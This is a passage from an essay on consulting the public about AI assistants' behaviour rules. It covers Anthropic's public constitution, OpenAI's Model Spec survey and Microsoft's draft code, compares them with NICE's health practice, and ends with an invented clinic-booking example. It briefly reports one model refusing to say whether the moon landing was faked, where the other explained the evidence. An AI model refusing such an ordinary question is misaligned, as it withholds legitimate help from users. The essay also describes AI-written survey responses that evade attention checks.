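3. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that got in was 0.723.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle.

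The consensus score is

share of the larger group that agrees × share of the smaller group that agrees.

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement, about 80% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 and fails. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% in each to pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which seems too harsh, since a simple majority falls well short of the cut-off. The criticism is fairer for minorities that do not vote as a bloc. If a rule would harm 10% of each group and everyone else supports it, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes.

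Merging duplicates also meant that each idea counted only once, no matter how many people had suggested it. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. It left out statements that the AI should have emotions or should never give advice because they had too little support. The two groups disagreed over whether the AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the constitution included neither principle.

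The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. In this training, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the assistant learns from those choices. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

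The publicly guided model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions. That could still reflect what the public wanted, since people can want an assistant to be impartial without being impartial themselves. But the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. Participants had also voted on each principle separately, so the model had to resolve any conflicts between them.

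Anthropic kept Claude's constitution after the experiment. In its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company said that it had added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the Model Spec, a document OpenAI had already written. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant considered between five and 20 requests where good behaviour is debatable, ranked four answers to each one and explained the ranking. Participants did not review the Model Spec. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

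Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is a rough guide to support for the Spec, because the model used to interpret it had already been trained on human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, that training may explain why the model's ranking matched the participants' views.

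Researchers, and in a separate exercise a model, proposed changes that would narrow the gaps, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives three of the outcomes:

| What many participants favoured | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | It clarified what the Spec already allowed |
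| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but safeguards needed more work |

OpenAI adopted a change that clarified an existing permission and rejected a proposal that would have changed a principle. The rejection is consistent with OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, which bars individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews them before they are sent. OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final wording reflected what they had meant.

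### What developers now say about consultation

OpenAI has sought comments on its Model Spec since it published the first version in 2024. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a newsletter article from that time, reported that the company was accepting comments until 22 May but had not said whether or how it would use them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* later described pilot studies with about 1,000 people and an ambition to consult more broadly. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback, including collective alignment, to help keep people in control of how AI behaves, but this investment does not in itself oblige OpenAI to follow the feedback.

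Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company said in its announcement that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a public consultation on Microsoft's draft code. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and will guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft therefore asked for comments before its rules took effect, whereas NICE commissioned its main severity survey after its rules did. But people who comment on a 37-page draft are unlikely to resemble the population, so their responses can reveal objections without showing how common they are.

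### How far people agree about AI behaviour

The high agreement in these two studies is partly due to the questions the researchers asked. When people describe in their own words how an AI should behave, they mention different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 such answers from 75 countries, collected by an earlier project called PRISM. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and no other value came up in more than 23%.

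The answers averaged 40 words, so people mentioned whatever came to mind first, and the half who didn't mention truthfulness would not necessarily tolerate falsehoods. Those who did mention it meant different things by it. Some wanted sources that experts accept, some wanted every side of an argument, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought developers suppress. An assistant can't always satisfy all three groups.

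Two features divided people outright:

| Feature | Share who mentioned it | For | Against | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 15% | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Guardrails on content | 11% | 65% | 23% | 11% |

(The last three columns are shares of those who mentioned the feature.)

The two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately with each other, so small differences between these figures mean little. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that because models still invent facts, current training methods must be failing to identify what users want. This seems doubtful, since a developer can know that users want accuracy and still find it hard to achieve.

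OpenAI's researchers found similar conflicts when they returned to the 2025 survey. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 requests. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. On average, raters favoured an answer that left out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and also one that explained the Islamic context. (Some averages come from one person, because only the writer rated each criterion that a participant added.)

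The researchers also made a shorter list of at most four compatible criteria for each request. The list for polygyny left out both criteria on religion and kept less divisive ones, such as a neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views in their sample.

They then tested scores based on the criteria with 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. The scores predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the order of the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. A developer who reports only the second figure would overstate how well the scores predict individual preferences.

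Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* that opinions about new technologies change quickly but the values behind them are steadier. He cites a survey in which over 90% of Americans supported free speech, gender equality and physical safety. As in Oregon's community meetings, though, agreeing on a list of values does not settle what to do when two of them conflict. Nelson accepts this and wants people to deliberate about how the values apply.

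### Four comparisons with health agencies

An AI developer has more to gain from particular answers than most health agencies do. The drug industry's trade association paid for a survey on severity, but NICE controlled the rule. An AI developer commissions the survey, chooses the questions, writes the rule and sells the product. This does not prove bias. OpenAI held back tailored political content and erotica, even though both might have attracted customers. OpenAI and the team behind the public constitution released their data, so outsiders can check the analysis, though not the choice of questions.

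Developers have done less than health agencies to explain how a rule would harm other people. In NICE's dialogue on severity, participants learned that other patients would lose care, and many became more cautious. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A tailored political message helps the person who requests it, but thousands of such messages might manipulate voters. Participants might have supported tailored content even after considering that risk, but the survey results don't show whether they would have.

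OpenAI's disclosure of the proposals it rejected compares well with health care practice. It named the proposals and gave reasons, much as NICE did when it rejected its Citizens Council's advice on the rule of rescue. Anthropic also published examples of statements it left out and described its own doubtful decisions. Readers know OpenAI's argument about political targeting and can dispute it, but they can't see how reviewers weighed it against the company's other plans.

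Appeals are the weakest point. Drug companies and patient groups can appeal against a NICE recommendation, and a court can review it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a way for participants or users to appeal against a rule in its behaviour document. Users can complain or switch to another assistant, which gives them some power NHS patients lack. But switching does not help someone treated badly by another person's assistant.

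### Where the comparison breaks down

Health agencies answer to governments and courts, usually serve one country and divide a limited budget or supply of organs. AI companies also have to obey the law, but they can rewrite the rules for their assistants without government approval. Their assistants serve many countries, and no single electorate includes all their users. These users are hard to represent in a survey. Outside the United States, OpenAI's sample averaged about 37 people per country, which would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for each country even with perfect random sampling.

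An assistant can also adapt to each user, while a kidney can go to only one patient. If one user wants warmth and another finds it creepy, the assistant can be warm with only the first, and neither loses anything. Many people in the PRISM survey distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. For such matters, a developer needs only a sensible default and a setting that people can find, not a national verdict or a weight.

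The health care precedent is more relevant when an assistant's conduct affects people other than its user, as with political targeting, help with dangerous activities or access to a scarce service. Letting each user choose how the assistant behaves in these cases would leave out the people who bear the consequences.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participation burdens communities with working out and explaining their values, and that some have fewer resources for this than others. A developer that relies on volunteers in every country may therefore hear most from places that already have well-funded civic groups.

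### Answers written by AI

Health researchers have long dealt with careless respondents, but language models can now produce survey answers that look careful but don't reflect any person's views. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completes online surveys while posing as a person. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch people who are not reading.

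Real participants also use AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the workers they hired on Mechanical Turk used a language model to write summaries. They hired only 44 people, and the share may be lower in surveys because giving an opinion is less tedious than summarising a text. But OpenAI used participants' written explanations to interpret their rankings, and these explanations are the easiest part of a survey to hand over to a model.

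Open consultations are easier to distort because anyone can respond. In a consultation with 200 replies, about the size of the British one on NICE's threshold, adding 13 invented replies to the losing side would reverse a 53–47 percent result. Repeated paragraphs exposed the campaign over organ allocation, but a language model can reword every copy.

AI developers also risk mistaking a chatbot's answers for public support for their own rules. If respondents use a chatbot to answer questions about how chatbots should behave, its answers will partly reflect the rules its developer trained it to follow. Inviting people by post and holding some discussions in person would reduce the risk, though both cost more than an online panel.

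### An invented example: ranking people for an appointment

Suppose a company supplies a booking assistant to skin clinics. One clinic has ten early appointments a week and many more requests. At present the assistant gives each appointment to whoever replies first, which favours people who can check their phones at work.

The company announces that it will treat the public's answers as an input and will not rank patients by race, disability or blame, whatever respondents want. Its first draft of a question asks whether patients with the greatest need should come first. Nearly everyone would say yes, because the question does not mention anyone who loses. The researchers replace it with a choice:

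> Ann has waited six weeks with a stable rash. Ben has waited two weeks, and a nurse thinks delay could do him lasting harm. If Ben gets today's appointment, Ann will wait another three weeks. Should Ann get it, should Ben get it, or should they have an equal chance?

Before the survey, 24 people meet for two days with a receptionist, a dermatologist and patients who have waited a long time. They point out that patients, or the patients' own AI assistants, could exaggerate symptoms, so they want a nurse to judge urgency. They also suggest keeping each offer open for four hours.

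The company then surveys 2,000 people, whom it invites by post. Of these, 60% choose Ben, 15% choose Ann and 25% want an equal chance. The median respondent thinks someone like Ann should come before Ben only after waiting at least five weeks longer than he has. That suggests a formula:

score = weeks waited + 5 if a nurse considers the case urgent

Ben scores 7 and Ann scores 6, so Ben comes first. But a patient who has waited eight weeks with a stable rash scores 8 and would come before Ben. When the researchers show respondents this ranking, 65% reject it, although it follows from the median answer. The company then tests a simpler rule that always puts urgent patients first. It explains that nobody else would be seen in a week with ten urgent cases, and 70% accept the rule.

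The survey also finds that 55% would put parents of young children first among equally urgent patients. The company decides against this and publishes the following rule:

- **Urgency:** a nurse decides who is urgent, and urgent patients come first. Some other patients will wait longer as a result.
- **Waiting time:** among equally urgent patients, whoever has waited longest comes first.
- **Offers:** each offer stays open for four hours, so that people at work have time to reply.
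- **Family:** the assistant does not ask about children. Most respondents wanted priority for parents, but this would repeatedly put people without children last, and patients would have to disclose their family circumstances to get care.
- **Appeals:** patients can ask for their place in the queue and the reason for it. A member of the clinic's staff will review any complaint within two working days and can change the decision.

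The company also publishes the survey questions and results, and promises to reconsider the rule after a year in light of the complaints. The whole process might take six months, which would be reasonable for a rule that hundreds of clinics will use, but too long for deciding how cheerful the assistant should sound when it confirms a booking.
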